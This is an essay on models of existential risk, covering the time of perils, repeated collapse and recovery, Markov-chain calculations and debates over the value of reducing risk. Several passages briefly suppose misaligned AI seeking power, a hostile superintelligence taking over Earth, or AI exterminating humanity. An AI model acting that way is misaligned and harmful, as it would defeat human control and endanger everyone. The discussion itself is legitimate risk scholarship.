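# Existential risk as a repeatable process: models in which civilisation can be set back and face the same dangers again

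## One hurdle or many: the two pictures of existential risk

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential. An existential risk is a risk of such an event. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in the early 2000s, and most of the dangers that he and later writers discuss are human-made, such as nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and machines more intelligent than people. Bostrom (2009) explains this emphasis in *The Future of Humanity*. Humans have survived volcanic eruptions and meteor strikes for tens of thousands of years, so these hazards are unlikely to wipe out the species soon, but we have no such record of surviving the new technologies.

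The definition covers more than extinction because some futures in which people survive would be about as bad. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, lists several. In one, a nuclear war leaves a much smaller population living at subsistence level, and advanced civilisation never re-emerges. In another, an oppressive regime takes permanent control of the world. These outcomes count as existential catastrophes only if they are permanent. If the survivors of the nuclear war rebuilt their industry after five hundred years, the war would have been terrible but not an existential catastrophe, and a week after the war nobody could be sure whether they would recover. Greaves likewise notes that an observer writing shortly after the regime took over could not know that it would last.

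A setback is a catastrophe that returns civilisation to an earlier technological stage without ruling out any future outright. Two pictures of existential risk differ in how much a setback matters in the long run. In the first, humanity faces a single hurdle, and a setback only delays the attempt to clear it. In the second, the survivors must face the hurdle again and may fail the next time.

### The single hurdle

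The single-hurdle picture owes much to one page of Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), where he compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the people alive, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thinks the difference between the two wars is "very much greater" than the difference between peace and the 99% war, though he supposes that most people think the opposite.

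Parfit's reason is the length of the future. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. If that possible history were compressed into one day, the roughly five thousand years so far would take up a little under half a second. A war that killed 99% of people would destroy most of what exists now, but a war that killed everyone would also destroy the rest of that possible history. Parfit expects two quite different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians care about the total sum of happiness, while the other group cares about the highest achievements in science, art and justice, most of which would also lie ahead. Greaves points out that it is less clear what "person-affecting" views, which hold, roughly, that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, imply about the badness of extinction.

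Parfit does not discuss what the surviving 1% do next. Yet his comparison needs them to do a great deal. They must rebuild, and what they rebuild must have about as good a chance at the remaining billion years as the civilisation that the war destroyed. David Thorstad, whose paper *High risk, low reward* opens by retelling the comparison, adds that recovery would take centuries. Centuries hardly register on this scale. Even a delay of ten thousand years uses up one part in a hundred thousand of a billion. So if lost time is the only lasting cost, the 99% war barely dents the long-run future, however terrible it is for the people in it. Bostrom draws the contrast in a single line: a collapse from which humanity recovers is "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". (He also suggests that, morally, perhaps people should simply regard both kinds of disaster as unimaginably bad.)

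The single-hurdle picture implicitly assumes that a civilisation that recovers from a setback is back on course with no lasting harm. This assumption is a problem if that course leads back to the same dangers.

### The time of perils

The astronomer Carl Sagan, who named this dangerous period, argues in *Pale Blue Dot* (1994) that the present is the first time in the planet's history when a species has become a danger to itself through its own voluntary actions. As evidence, he points to the worrying delays between inventing technologies and understanding their dangers. Chemists invented CFCs, a family of industrial gases, in the 1920s and 1930s, but scientists didn't discover that the gases attack the ozone layer until 1974. Nuclear weapons date from 1945, but no one understood the global effects of a thermonuclear war until 1983. Sagan thinks it likely that there are other self-made dangers,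 some perhaps more serious, that we haven't discovered yet.

He then imagines the same story on many worlds. Intelligence evolves, discovers the laws of nature, and quickly acquires the power to save and take lives on an unprecedented scale. Some civilisations set limits on how they may use that power and "safely pass through the time of perils", while others perish. The phrase "time of perils" now commonly means a period in which technology has made self-destruction possible but civilisation has not yet reached lasting safety. Thorstad uses the name "time of perils hypothesis" for the claim that humanity is in such a period, and that risk will stay high for several centuries, then fall to a low level if humanity survives. He doubts that the evidence supports it.

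Sagan's solution is to settle other worlds, because the technology that threatens the species also makes this possible, and a disaster on one world would probably spare the rest. Other writers expect safety to come from better institutions or from superintelligent machines. The general name for such safety is existential security. Michael Aird's *What is existential security* quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who defines it as a place where existential risk is "low and stays low".

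A run is one passage through the time of perils. In Sagan's picture, each civilisation makes only one run, and either gets through safely or perishes. The picture doesn't include civilisations that destroy their cities, live by farming for a thousand years and then reinvent nuclear weapons.

A few pages later, though, Sagan considers something close to it. He asks why we should not deliberately give up dangerous technology and live in a simple agricultural society that could not damage the planet. He answers that such a culture would be unstable in the long run, because envy, competition and the wish for a better life would persist under the surface, and somebody would eventually seize a local advantage. Sagan is writing about a deliberate retreat, but the reasoning also applies to a forced one. If people who chose a simple life would eventually return to dangerous technology, people forced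 into one by war presumably would too. A setback would then take civilisation out of the time of perils only for a while.

### Many runs

In the rival picture, a run can end in three ways: existential catastrophe, existential security, or a setback, after which a new run may begin. *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* (Arepo, 2025), a pseudonymous essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines recovery as regaining technology up to, but not beyond, the point where a civilisation could cause its own collapse. By that definition, a recovered civilisation still has the time of perils ahead of it. The chance of a great future after a setback is therefore the chance of recovering multiplied by the chance of then getting through that period. Arepo complains that a fairly large literature addresses recovery while almost nobody has studied what comes after it. He guesses that this is because people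 take humanity's having built a technological civilisation once as proof that it can do so as often as it needs to. That is a fair argument about rebuilding, but it has no bearing on whether the rebuilt civilisation would survive its own weapons, since the present one has not yet shown that it can survive its own.

Bostrom had described repeated collapse years earlier, as one of four families of scenarios for humanity. The others are extinction, a plateau at or somewhat above the present level of technology, and a "posthuman" condition that differs radically from any human life so far. He distinguishes local collapse from global collapse. Every historical example is local. When Rome fell, for instance, other societies carried on. Nuclear war or growing interdependence between regions might make civilisation as a whole vulnerable.

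If civilisation collapses as a whole and nobody can ever rebuild it, the collapse counts as an existential disaster, though Bostrom finds it hard to think of a plausible collapse that people survive but can never recover from. If people do rebuild, the new civilisation either lasts or collapses in turn, and the cycle repeats.

Bostrom thinks a cycle of collapse and recovery could repeat for ever only if its cause were strangely well tuned. The cause would have to bring down every advanced civilisation, including the lucky and the careful ones, because otherwise one of them would sooner or later escape. It could also never be strong enough to kill everybody. He adds an argument from probability. Suppose each cycle has some chance of ending the pattern, through extinction or through a breakthrough to something beyond it. If that chance is 10%, the pattern has only about a 12% chance of outlasting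 twenty cycles, and the figure keeps falling towards zero with further cycles. The pattern ends with probability one unless the chance of an ending shrinks fast enough from cycle to cycle. If that chance halved every time (10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on), the pattern would have roughly an 81% chance of never stopping.

Bostrom's argument counts against recurrent collapse as humanity's permanent condition, but not as a phase humanity might pass through. Such a phase could matter a great deal, since each extra cycle is another chance to go extinct or to reach safety. Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely each outcome is to come first, which takes a little mathematics.

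### Hazard, survival and Markov chains

The hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in the next period, given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard of existential catastrophe is 10% per century, humanity has a 90% chance of surviving one century, an 81% chance of surviving two (0.9 × 0.9), and about a 35% chance of surviving ten (0.9 to the power 10). The ten hazards can't be added to give a 100% chance of catastrophe, because each century's hazard applies only if humanity has survived the centuries before it.

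The time of perils is a case in which the hazard falls over time. With a hazard of 10% per century for three centuries and 0.1% for the next seven, the probability of surviving the same thousand years rises from 35% to about 72%. But even a hazard of 0.1% per century, sustained for a million years, leaves a survival probability of about 1 in 22,000. This is why, as Aird explains, existential security requires a yearly risk that either keeps trending downwards or is extremely low to begin with.

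A single hazard rate can describe only one kind of event. To include setbacks and recoveries, modellers use a Markov chain, a model of moves between states in which the chances of the next move depend only on the present state. The table extends the 10% example with invented figures. Each row gives the chances that civilisation will be in each state one century later.

| State now | Time of perils | Rebuilding | Existential security | Existential catastrophe |
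|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time of perils | 80% | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Rebuilding | 20% | 79% | 0% | 1% |
| Existential security | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Existential catastrophe | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

According to the table, a civilisation that starts in the time of perils has an 18.05% chance of existential catastrophe over two centuries. This is the sum of 10% for catastrophe in the first century, 8% for staying in the time of perils and then suffering catastrophe in the second, and 0.05% (5% of 1%) for collapsing first and dying out while rebuilding. The chance of being in the time of perils at the end is 65%, including one percentage point from histories in which civilisation collapsed and recovered. The last two rows show absorbing states, which civilisation never leaves once it enters them.

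Requiring the probabilities to depend only on the present state is a strong condition. It means that a civilisation in its second time of perils has the same transition probabilities as one in its first, whatever it has learned and however much coal it has burned. Modellers can relax this by including history in the states. One version of Arepo's model in *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* labels each state with the number of collapses so far, so that the probabilities can change with that number.

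### What the models are for

Researchers can use chains of this kind to estimate the probability that humanity eventually fails, over however many runs it gets. This can be much higher than the probability that it fails in the present run.

Extinction removes the whole chance of a great future, while a setback removes part of it, so the natural way to compare them is by the share of that chance the setback removes. Arepo expresses this share in "units of extinction". Suppose a civilisation has one century of 10% hazard left before it reaches security, so its chance of getting there is 90%. A war then throws it back to the start of a three-century time of perils with the same hazard in each century. If it is certain to rebuild, its chance is now 0.9 to the power 3, about 73%. The war has removed 17 of the 90 percentage points, or 19% of what extinction would have removed, even though recovery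 was guaranteed and the second run was no more dangerous per century than the first. The lasting loss is therefore not close to zero, but Parfit's ranking still holds. On this measure, it would fail only if the setback cut the chance by more than half, to below 45%.

The value of reducing either danger also depends on how likely it is and how much anyone can change that likelihood. Arepo concludes that people who care about the long-run future should work to prevent catastrophes short of extinction "almost as urgently" as extinction itself. One reader commented on the essay that the model does not establish this, because converting a catastrophe into units of extinction does not guarantee a large result, and the conclusion depends on the numbers.

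## Risk per period, and what it implies about the value of survival

How bad a setback is depends on how good humanity's prospects were before it, and so on how dangerous the later centuries would have been anyway. The simplest models of that danger leave out setbacks, so in each century humanity either survives or goes extinct. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, credits the basic model to Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. He finds that in most versions of it, a high level of existential risk either makes no difference to the value of reducing that risk or lowers that value. This is a problem for the many people who put the risk this century at around 20% and conclude that reducing it must be astronomically valuable.

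### The basic model

If each century of human existence has the same value v and the same extinction risk r, and counts only if humanity survives it, then the present century contributes v(1 − r) in expectation, the next contributes v(1 − r)², and so on without end. The series sums to v(1 − r)/r. At a risk of 20% per century, the whole future is worth only 4v, or four centuries like this one. At 0.1%, it is worth 999v.

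If somebody reduces this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later risks unchanged, the chance of surviving the century rises by fr. Surviving gives humanity the value of this century, v, plus the same prospects it has today, worth v(1 − r)/r, for a total of v/r. The reduction is therefore worth fr × v/r, which equals fv because r cancels.

At 20% risk, for example, halving the risk adds ten percentage points to the chance of survival, and survival is worth 5v. At 2% risk, halving it adds only one point, but survival is worth 50v because the future is much safer. Halving the risk is therefore worth 0.5v in both cases.

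Since f cannot exceed 1, reducing this century's risk alone cannot be worth more than v. That is still a lot, because v is the value of a century of life for everyone on Earth, and Thorstad accepts that work on existential risk may be well worth paying for. But the cap rules out arguments in which a tiny reduction in risk outweighs everything else. A cut of one trillionth would be worth at most a trillionth of v, and Thorstad thinks lifting several people out of poverty might do more good.

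Halving a 20% risk is arguably harder than halving a 2% risk, which is a reason to compare reductions of equal percentage points instead. On that comparison, high risk weakens the case for reducing it. If f now stands for the amount subtracted from r, the reduction is worth fv/r, which falls as r rises. Taking a tenth of a percentage point off a risk of 0.2% is worth 0.5v, while taking it off a risk of 20% is worth a hundredth as much.

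*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) applies this to a published estimate. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie considered a $250 billion programme that cuts the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1% of its original level, for a population of ten billion over the next million years. On their highest estimate of the risk, the programme costs between $0.125 and $5 for each year of life it saves. Thorstad points out that they counted the whole million years as though nothing else could cut them short. If the total risk from all causes is 20% per century, the cost rises to between $50 and $200. If the programme lowers the risk only in the present century, the cost rises to between $250 and $1,000, which is more than the $100 or so that he takes as a benchmark for the best global health charities.

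### A growing future, and protection that lasts

The assumption that every century has the same value looks too pessimistic, because future centuries may have more people, living longer and better lives. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad lets the value of the nth century be n times v (linear growth), n² times v (quadratic) or n³ times v (cubic). Reducing this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth fv/r under linear growth and fv(2 − r)/r² under quadratic growth. The table gives the value of a 10% relative reduction, in units of v.

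| Growth in value | r = 20% | r = 2% | r = 0.2% | r = 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Linear | 0.5 | 5 | 50 | 500 |
| Quadratic | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 | about 5 million |
| Cubic | 60.5 | 73,505 | about 75 million | about 75 billion |

Growth makes every cut in risk more valuable, but the effect is far larger when risk is low, because a civilisation with a 20% chance of dying out each century seldom lasts long enough to grow much.

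We would expect cubic growth if people settled the stars in all directions at a constant speed. Thorstad doubts that they would expand so single-mindedly, and the expansion would have to begin soon to make much difference. Value might even shrink. In *Three mistakes*, Thorstad reports a projection by the demographers Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which falling birth rates leave only twenty to thirty billion people still to be born, even if nothing ever kills humanity off.

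The sum is infinite if value grows exponentially, multiplying each century by a factor of at least 1/(1 − r). At 20% risk, this requires growth of only 25% per century, which is slow by modern standards. Thorstad replies that such growth cannot go on for ever. At 2.1% a year, income per person would pass 10^100 dollars within 110 centuries. His conclusion therefore depends on growth eventually slowing, which seems a safe assumption.

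Our efforts would also be worth more if they reduced risk in later centuries, perhaps by founding institutions that last. But if those institutions removed all risk for N centuries, the gain would be only Nv, because humanity would then face the same prospects as today. Cutting risk by a fraction f in every century forever is worth v/r times f/(1 − f). At 20% risk per century, a permanent 10% cut is worth five-ninths of a century, and even a permanent 90% cut is worth only 45 centuries. The value grows without limit as f approaches 1, but Thorstad knows of no proposal that would permanently eliminate existential risk.

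He makes a related complaint about a well-known calculation by Bostrom. If the Earth could support 10 to the power 16 future lives over a billion years, Bostrom reasons, then lowering existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth a hundred million lives. The arithmetic works only if the reduction is in total risk over the whole billion years. To have even a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of lasting that long, humanity would have to keep its risk below about two in a million per century for ten million centuries. The reduction is therefore enormous, despite how small the figure sounds, unless something else will lower the risk anyway.

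### When the danger is temporary

The time of perils hypothesis supplies that something. Suppose that the risk is r for N centuries, including this one, and then drops for good to a much lower level, r_l. A future at the lower risk is worth v(1 − r_l)/r_l, which we can write as S. A relative cut of f in this century's risk is now worth

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N − 1) × S.

The part before the plus sign comes from the dangerous centuries and can never exceed v. Large values come from the part after it. The cut adds fr to the chance of surviving this century. Humanity must then survive the other N − 1 dangerous centuries, and S is what it gains if it survives them all. This is Thorstad's table for a 10% cut when r is 20%, again in units of v.

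| Later risk per century | N = 2 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16.0 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160.0 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

With two dangerous centuries and a later risk of 0.1%, the cut is worth sixteen centuries. (One sentence in Thorstad's text gives 160, but that is the figure for a later risk of 0.01%.) With fifty dangerous centuries it is worth 0.1v whatever happens afterwards, as in the basic model, because the chance of surviving fifty centuries at 20% risk per century is about 1 in 70,000. Thorstad compares this to someone with a 20% chance of dying each day. It makes sense for them to spend a lot on staying alive if the danger lasts for a weekend, but if it lasts for a year, they are almost certain to die whatever they do and might as well enjoy the time they have.

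A short time of perils also reverses the effect of pessimism, so that somebody who thinks the risk is high has more reason to work on it. The product r(1 − r)^(N − 1) is largest when r equals 1/N, which is 50% for two centuries of perils. In that case, with a later risk of 0.1%, a 10% cut in the present risk is worth about 2v if that risk is 2%, and 16v if it is 20%. If the perils last twenty centuries, though, the product is largest at 5%, and any higher risk makes the work less valuable.

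### Why would the risk fall?

People who think existential risk is high usually blame new technology. Thorstad replies that future technology will be even more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests risk will rise. Anyone who expects risk to fall by a factor of a hundred or more within a few centuries needs to explain why.

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser. Thorstad finds this short on detail and tries to supply some. Humanity might become more united, so that governments cared about everyone's survival and not only their own citizens'. For a country with 5% of the world's people, this would multiply the number of people its government cares about by twenty. For India and China, with more than 15% each, it would multiply the number by less than seven. Even if risk fell by a factor of twenty, 20% would become 1%, and in the table a later risk of 1% never makes the cut worth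 more than 1.6v. Governments might also become more patient, for instance by appointing commissioners to speak for future generations, but Thorstad expects voters to reject a government much more patient than they are.

Sagan's remedy, settling other planets, would help against asteroids and volcanoes, but these are a small part of the risk. Ord puts all natural risks over the next century at about one in ten thousand, and total existential risk at one in six. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would be safe from a hostile superintelligent machine that had taken over the Earth, or from scientists who had designed a pathogen to kill everybody. Colonies around distant stars might be safer, since a disaster could take years to reach them, but nobody will live there for many millennia.

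These objections show only that the proposed explanations are incomplete, so risk may still fall. Thorstad also leaves aside, as too large a topic for his paper, the explanation that advanced AI might end the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage the risks.

### Rich enough to be careful

The explanation that Thorstad takes most seriously comes from economics. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and survival more, so they spend more on safety. Some economists think pollution follows this pattern, rising while a country industrialises and falling once it is rich. They call this hump-shaped path a Kuznets curve. Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed in 2020 that existential risk follows the same curve.

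In his early draft, risk rises with consumption and falls with the output of a separate safety sector. Thorstad objects that most people who worry about engineered pathogens or rogue AI are worried about the technology itself, not about consumption. He adds that safety research can be dangerous too, since learning to deflect asteroids away from the Earth would also teach people to deflect them towards it. Even if a sensible society would spend enough on safety, ours may not, because every country would rather let others pay.

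In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) rebuilt the model so that the hazard rate depends on the level of technology, A, and on x, the share of potential output that society consumes. Society gives up the rest for safety, for instance by banning a risky production process or paying for pandemic detection. The hazard is proportional to A^α × x^β, where α and β are positive constants. Better technology raises the hazard if x stays the same. But β is larger than α, so a society that held consumption constant and put all further growth into safety would become safer.

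A planner then chooses x over time to maximise expected utility, giving less weight to later years. At first people are poor and the planner sacrifices nothing, so the hazard rises with technology. After a certain date the planner sacrifices more and more, and the hazard falls.

Whether the hazard falls fast enough for humanity to survive depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If γ is greater than 1, utility has a ceiling, so extra consumption eventually adds almost nothing, while the loss from extinction stays as large as ever. The planner then spends so much on safety that the hazard summed over all time is finite, and humanity has some chance of never destroying itself. If γ equals 1, the hazard still falls towards zero, but only in proportion to 1/t, where t is time. The sum is then infinite, and catastrophe is certain.

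Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate a case with γ at 1.5, which they consider a central estimate in economics, and today's hazard at about 0.1% a year. In this simulation, the hazard starts to fall roughly 25 years from now, and humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving its own technology from today onwards.

With their parameters, the hazard eventually declines by only 0.4% a year, so it halves about every 170 years and takes more than a thousand years to reach 0.1% per century. This is a long time of perils, yet the chance of surviving it is almost the same as the 64% chance of surviving two centuries at 20% risk per century. Thorstad's requirement that the period be short therefore amounts to a requirement that the total risk over the period be modest, which a long period with a declining hazard can meet.

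Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that the new version withstands Thorstad's criticism of the earlier draft. They seem to be right on his main point, since technology itself now drives the hazard. They also don't need a planner with special concern for the distant future, since the simulated planner discounts at 2% a year. The worry about asteroid deflection survives in another form, as a doubt about whether β exceeds α. If it does not, the only way to avoid catastrophe is to let consumption fall to zero, which the paper treats as another way for civilisation to end. The model also assumes a single planner who acts sensibly on everyone's behalf, which Thorstad thinks the world lacks.

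The paper's main question is whether to slow technology down. If the hazard depends only on the level of technology, stopping at today's level means facing today's hazard for ever, which makes catastrophe certain. Moving faster shortens the time spent at each dangerous level. In the simulation, a ten-year leap forward raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. Moving faster may not reduce transition risk, the danger of passing from one condition to another. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in a revision of *Existential Risk and Growth*, conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". The revised text, as quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), adds that if running experiments faster raises the hazard more than proportionally, faster growth increases transition risk, and the safest growth rate may be finite.

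### How confident does one have to be?

*Charting the precipice* (Bernard, 2023), a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, examines the route that Thorstad leaves aside. On this view, the main danger is AI whose goals conflict with ours, and the way out is AI that shares our goals and then deals with every other threat. Bernard breaks the argument for giving overwhelming priority to work on aligning AI into 18 premises. Some concern the danger now, such as the premise that misaligned AI will seek power. Others set conditions for the way out. The aligned AI must stop anyone from building a misaligned one, stay aligned indefinitely, never fall into the wrong hands, and be able to prevent war and engineered plagues. The rest concern whether the future will be good and whether its size should count in ethics.

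If all 18 premises were necessary and independent, and each had a 50% chance of being true, the whole case would have a 0.00038% chance of being true. At 75% each, it would have a 0.56% chance. Bernard warns against taking these figures seriously. The premises are placeholders, several of them are likely to be true or false together, and multiplying a long list of probabilities tends to give misleadingly small answers. Bernard was also writing in 2023, and few people would now give only 50% to the premise that AI systems can plan and act as agents. Only five of the premises are about whether aligned AI would reduce risk and keep it low. If those five are independent and each has a 75% chance, their combined chance is 24%, which is far from negligible.

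Bernard also gives the main reply to all such doubts, which is that the time of perils hypothesis can greatly raise the value of reducing risk even if it is unlikely to be true. If you give a 10% chance to a two-century time of perils with a later risk of 0.1%, and a 90% chance to a constant risk of 20%, then cutting this century's risk by 10% is worth 0.1 × 16v plus 0.9 × 0.1v. This is about 1.7v, or seventeen times what the cut would be worth if the risk were certain to stay at 20%. With a later risk of 0.01%, the cut would be worth about 16v. One proponent whom Bernard quotes argues that if we are more than 50% likely to reach lasting safety, civilisation's life expectancy is nearly as long "on a log scale" as if we were certain to. Halving the chance only halves the expected length of the future, a small change when the estimates differ by factors of thousands.

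This seems to me the right way to read the models, and it weakens much of Thorstad's case. His working paper concludes that the hypothesis is "probably false", but a hypothesis that is probably false can still have a 10% chance of being true. He does establish that the value of the work depends heavily on how much credence one gives to a future with modest total danger early on and very little afterwards.

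The reply has its own weakness, which is that it can depend on very small probabilities. The lower the later risk is assumed to be, the less credence the argument needs. If a future in which risk drops to one in a million per century has a 1% chance, the same 10% cut is worth about 160v. Bernard thinks that anyone who relies on this version of the argument must be comfortable letting probabilities below 1% decide what they do. People who maximise expected value may accept that, but others will prefer a decision rule that gives small probabilities less weight. The objection is weak against a credence of 10%, since people buy insurance against much less likely events.

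### Extinction risk as a discount rate

Economists call the factor (1 − r), which shrinks the value of each later century in the basic model, a discount factor. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) ask how much of people's impatience the risk of extinction would justify. They assume each person has a constant chance m of dying in any period, and humanity has a constant chance M of going extinct.

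A selfish person discounts the future for both reasons, because being dead is the same to them whether or not everybody else is dead too. If births replace deaths, a person who cares about their descendants as much as themselves discounts only at the extinction hazard, M. Someone in the family will be there to enjoy whatever this generation saves unless everybody dies, so m drops out of the sum. The same holds, at least in the long run, for a planner who adds up everybody's welfare.

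Growiec and Prettner conclude that people who come to believe extinction is more likely should become less patient, and so less willing to pay now for later benefits, including avoiding extinction. They suggest that this helps explain why humanity spends so little on prevention. The only exception they name is a measure that people believe will lower the hazard, because they can then revise M downwards as they pay for it.

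That exception covers most of what anyone would want to fund. The explanation also looks weak because extinction risk can account for very little of the discount rates that Growiec and Prettner report. A risk of 20% per century is only about 0.2% a year, while they report rates of around 5% a year in models of the whole economy and an average of 33% in experiments on individuals. The paradox also depends on a constant hazard. If the time of perils is short, a higher present risk can make prevention more valuable.

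Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculate that a planner acting for all of humanity would pay large amounts to avoid extinction by AI, even if it were unlikely, and might prefer not to build such AI unless the risk could be eliminated. The planner could favour growth over safety only if utility had no ceiling, so that unlimited wealth could make up for the risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result also depends on utility having a ceiling.

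### What counts as surviving

In the models that Thorstad discusses, humanity survives a century if it does not go extinct. He writes in a footnote to *High risk, low reward* that separating extinction from other catastrophes may have interesting consequences, but that "the heightened importance of existential risk reduction will not be among them". In *Three mistakes* he gives his reasons for modelling extinction alone. The estimates he criticises do the same, and he doesn't want to be accused of fiddling with the assumptions. On many views, little of value would follow the other kinds of existential catastrophe, so including them might not change much, and it would complicate the models.

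These are fair reasons for leaving out catastrophes that ruin the future permanently. They don't apply to a setback, which may leave most of the future's value still achievable. Thorstad lists Martin Rees's estimate of a 50% chance by 2100 among the pessimistic ones, but Rees was estimating the chance that civilisation collapses, not the chance of extinction.

How much the omission matters depends on the model. If risk is 20% in every century for ever, a rebuilt civilisation has the same prospects as the one before it, and a setback loses only the value forgone during the collapse and recovery. The time of perils hypothesis, which makes preventing extinction so valuable, also makes setbacks much worse, because a rebuilt civilisation must face the dangerous centuries again. Suppose there are two centuries at 20% risk, followed by a risk of 0.1% per century. A civilisation that has survived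 the first century has a future worth about 800v. If a war then sends it back to the beginning, and it is certain to recover, its future is worth about 641v, even if we ignore the time that recovery takes.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's calculations assume that technology passes through each level only once, but they briefly note that a severe enough shock would make it repeat some levels. They imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard might be lower at first, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and other dangers of the past century again, and enough repetitions would presumably make a catastrophe inevitable. Their simulation begins in 1949, and its parameters imply a risk of about 4% from then until now. One return to 1949, with recovery at the same pace, would lower the chance of survival from 65% to about 62%.

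## Which outcomes are final

How often humanity could face the same dangers again depends on which outcomes are final. Existential catastrophe and existential security are final by definition, but we can't tell from the definitions alone which real events qualify. Another species might evolve after human extinction, a dictatorship that looks permanent might fall, and a civilisation spread across several stars might still collapse.

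### Absorbing and transient states

A state in a Markov chain is absorbing if the chance of staying in it is exactly 1. LibreTexts' *Absorbing Markov Chains* calls a chain absorbing if it has at least one such state and the process can reach one from every other state, perhaps in several steps. The other states in such a chain are transient, meaning that the process may return to them but eventually leaves for good. Some chains have states that are neither absorbing nor transient, and Dartmouth College's *Lecture 22* (2014) includes an exercise to invent one. A world that alternated forever between empires and dark ages would be an example, because it would always leave each state and later return to it.

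An absorbing chain with a finite number of states and fixed probabilities is certain to end in an absorbing state. Bostrom's cycle of collapse and recovery must stop for the same reason if the chance of an ending never shrinks.

*Existential Risk Modelling with Continuous-Time Markov Chains* (Huda, 2023) introduces the subject using the example of patients who are healthy, sick or dead. The yearly probabilities below are invented.

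| State this year | Healthy next year | Sick next year | Dead next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| Sick | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Dead | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Death is the only absorbing state, so everyone eventually dies. We can split this into two endings, dying from the sick state and dying from the healthy one. Let H and S be the average numbers of healthy and sick years ahead for somebody who is healthy now, counting this year. Every later healthy year follows either a healthy year or a recovery, so H = 1 + 0.9H + 0.5S. Similarly, S = 0.08H + 0.3S. Solving these equations gives H ≈ 23.3 and S ≈ 2.67. The chance of dying in any sick year is 20%, so the chance of dying from the sick state is 2.67 × 0.2, or about 53%. The chance of dying from the healthy state is 23.3 × 0.02, or about 47%.

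LibreTexts gives the general rule as B = NR, where B holds the chances of ending in each absorbing state from each transient state. N holds the expected number of visits to each transient state, and R holds the chances of moving from each transient state to each absorbing state in one step. N is the inverse of I − Q, where I is the identity matrix and Q holds the chances of moving among transient states in one step. For the invented table in the first section, this method gives an average of 6.6 centuries in the time of perils and 1.6 centuries rebuilding, with a 67% chance of ending in existential catastrophe and a 33% chance of ending in existential security.

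### Extinction and the next intelligent species

Strictly speaking, perhaps no outcome is final. Greaves points out that a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore an extinct humanity atom for atom. That possibility is too remote to plan for, but evolution might produce another intelligent species in the time the Earth has left.

In *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe*, Arepo makes extinction absorbing but leaves open whether it means the end of human descendants or of all sentient life on Earth. The choice can affect the chance that some civilisation from Earth eventually reaches security. Suppose that every catastrophe in the perils table is a human extinction, and that each time there is a 10% chance that a new species evolves and reaches a time of perils with the same odds. Counting these successors raises the chance of security from 33% to 35%, or to 49% if the chance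 of a successor is 50%.

That chance depends partly on how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) defines a hard step as one that needs a combination of random events that would certainly happen in unlimited time but was improbable in the time available. If human evolution required even one such step, intelligent life will be very rare, even on suitable planets. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) proposes that there were no hard steps. On this account, the early Earth was uninhabitable for humans and perhaps for some of the life forms that had to come before them, and each stage became possible as the environment changed.

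Human extinction would probably leave plenty of complex life, so even if there were hard steps, a successor species would have to repeat only those between the surviving animals and a technological species. If the hard steps all came early, a successor might arrive fairly soon, but if the last step was hard, the wait could easily exceed the time Earth will continue to support complex life, which *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (Tarsney 2019) conservatively puts at about 500 million years.

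The chance that another intelligent species replaces humans also depends on what killed them. A pathogen that killed only humans would leave chimpanzees alive, while an asteroid might kill every large animal on land. A hostile AI that exterminated humanity might remain and stop any successor. Replying to a reader, Arepo argued that re-evolution is a major factor only if humans die out fairly suddenly and leave a liveable planet. Arepo imagines that a new species would take 10 to 100 million years to evolve if most mammals had died, and doubts that this is long enough for fossil fuels to form again. If a fuel shortage had stopped humans, their successors would probably do no better.

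Tonn (2007), in *Futures Sustainability*, considers three probabilities: that humans avoid extinction, that a new intelligent species evolves if they don't, and that this species then avoids its own extinction. Human extinction would improve the prospects of life on Earth only if the product of the second and third exceeded the first. Tonn concludes that humans offer the best chance, which must be right if a successor would be no better at surviving than we are. But a successor could still make up for part of the loss. If humans and their successors each had a 33% chance of reaching lasting safety, and a successor had a 50% chance of evolving, human extinction would only halve the chance that life from Earth reaches it.

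Whether a successor's future would be as valuable as ours is a separate question. Greaves thinks we shouldn't give the species boundary too much weight, and that beings with our intelligence and capacity for welfare could replace us without this being a catastrophe.

### Collapse, stagnation and dystopia

Arepo's model has no separate final state for permanent stagnation or inescapable dystopia. It treats both as paths on which civilisation never reaches the stars, and it counts every case in which nobody escapes before the sun destroys the Earth as extinction. This includes a society that farms for a billion years and then dies with the planet.

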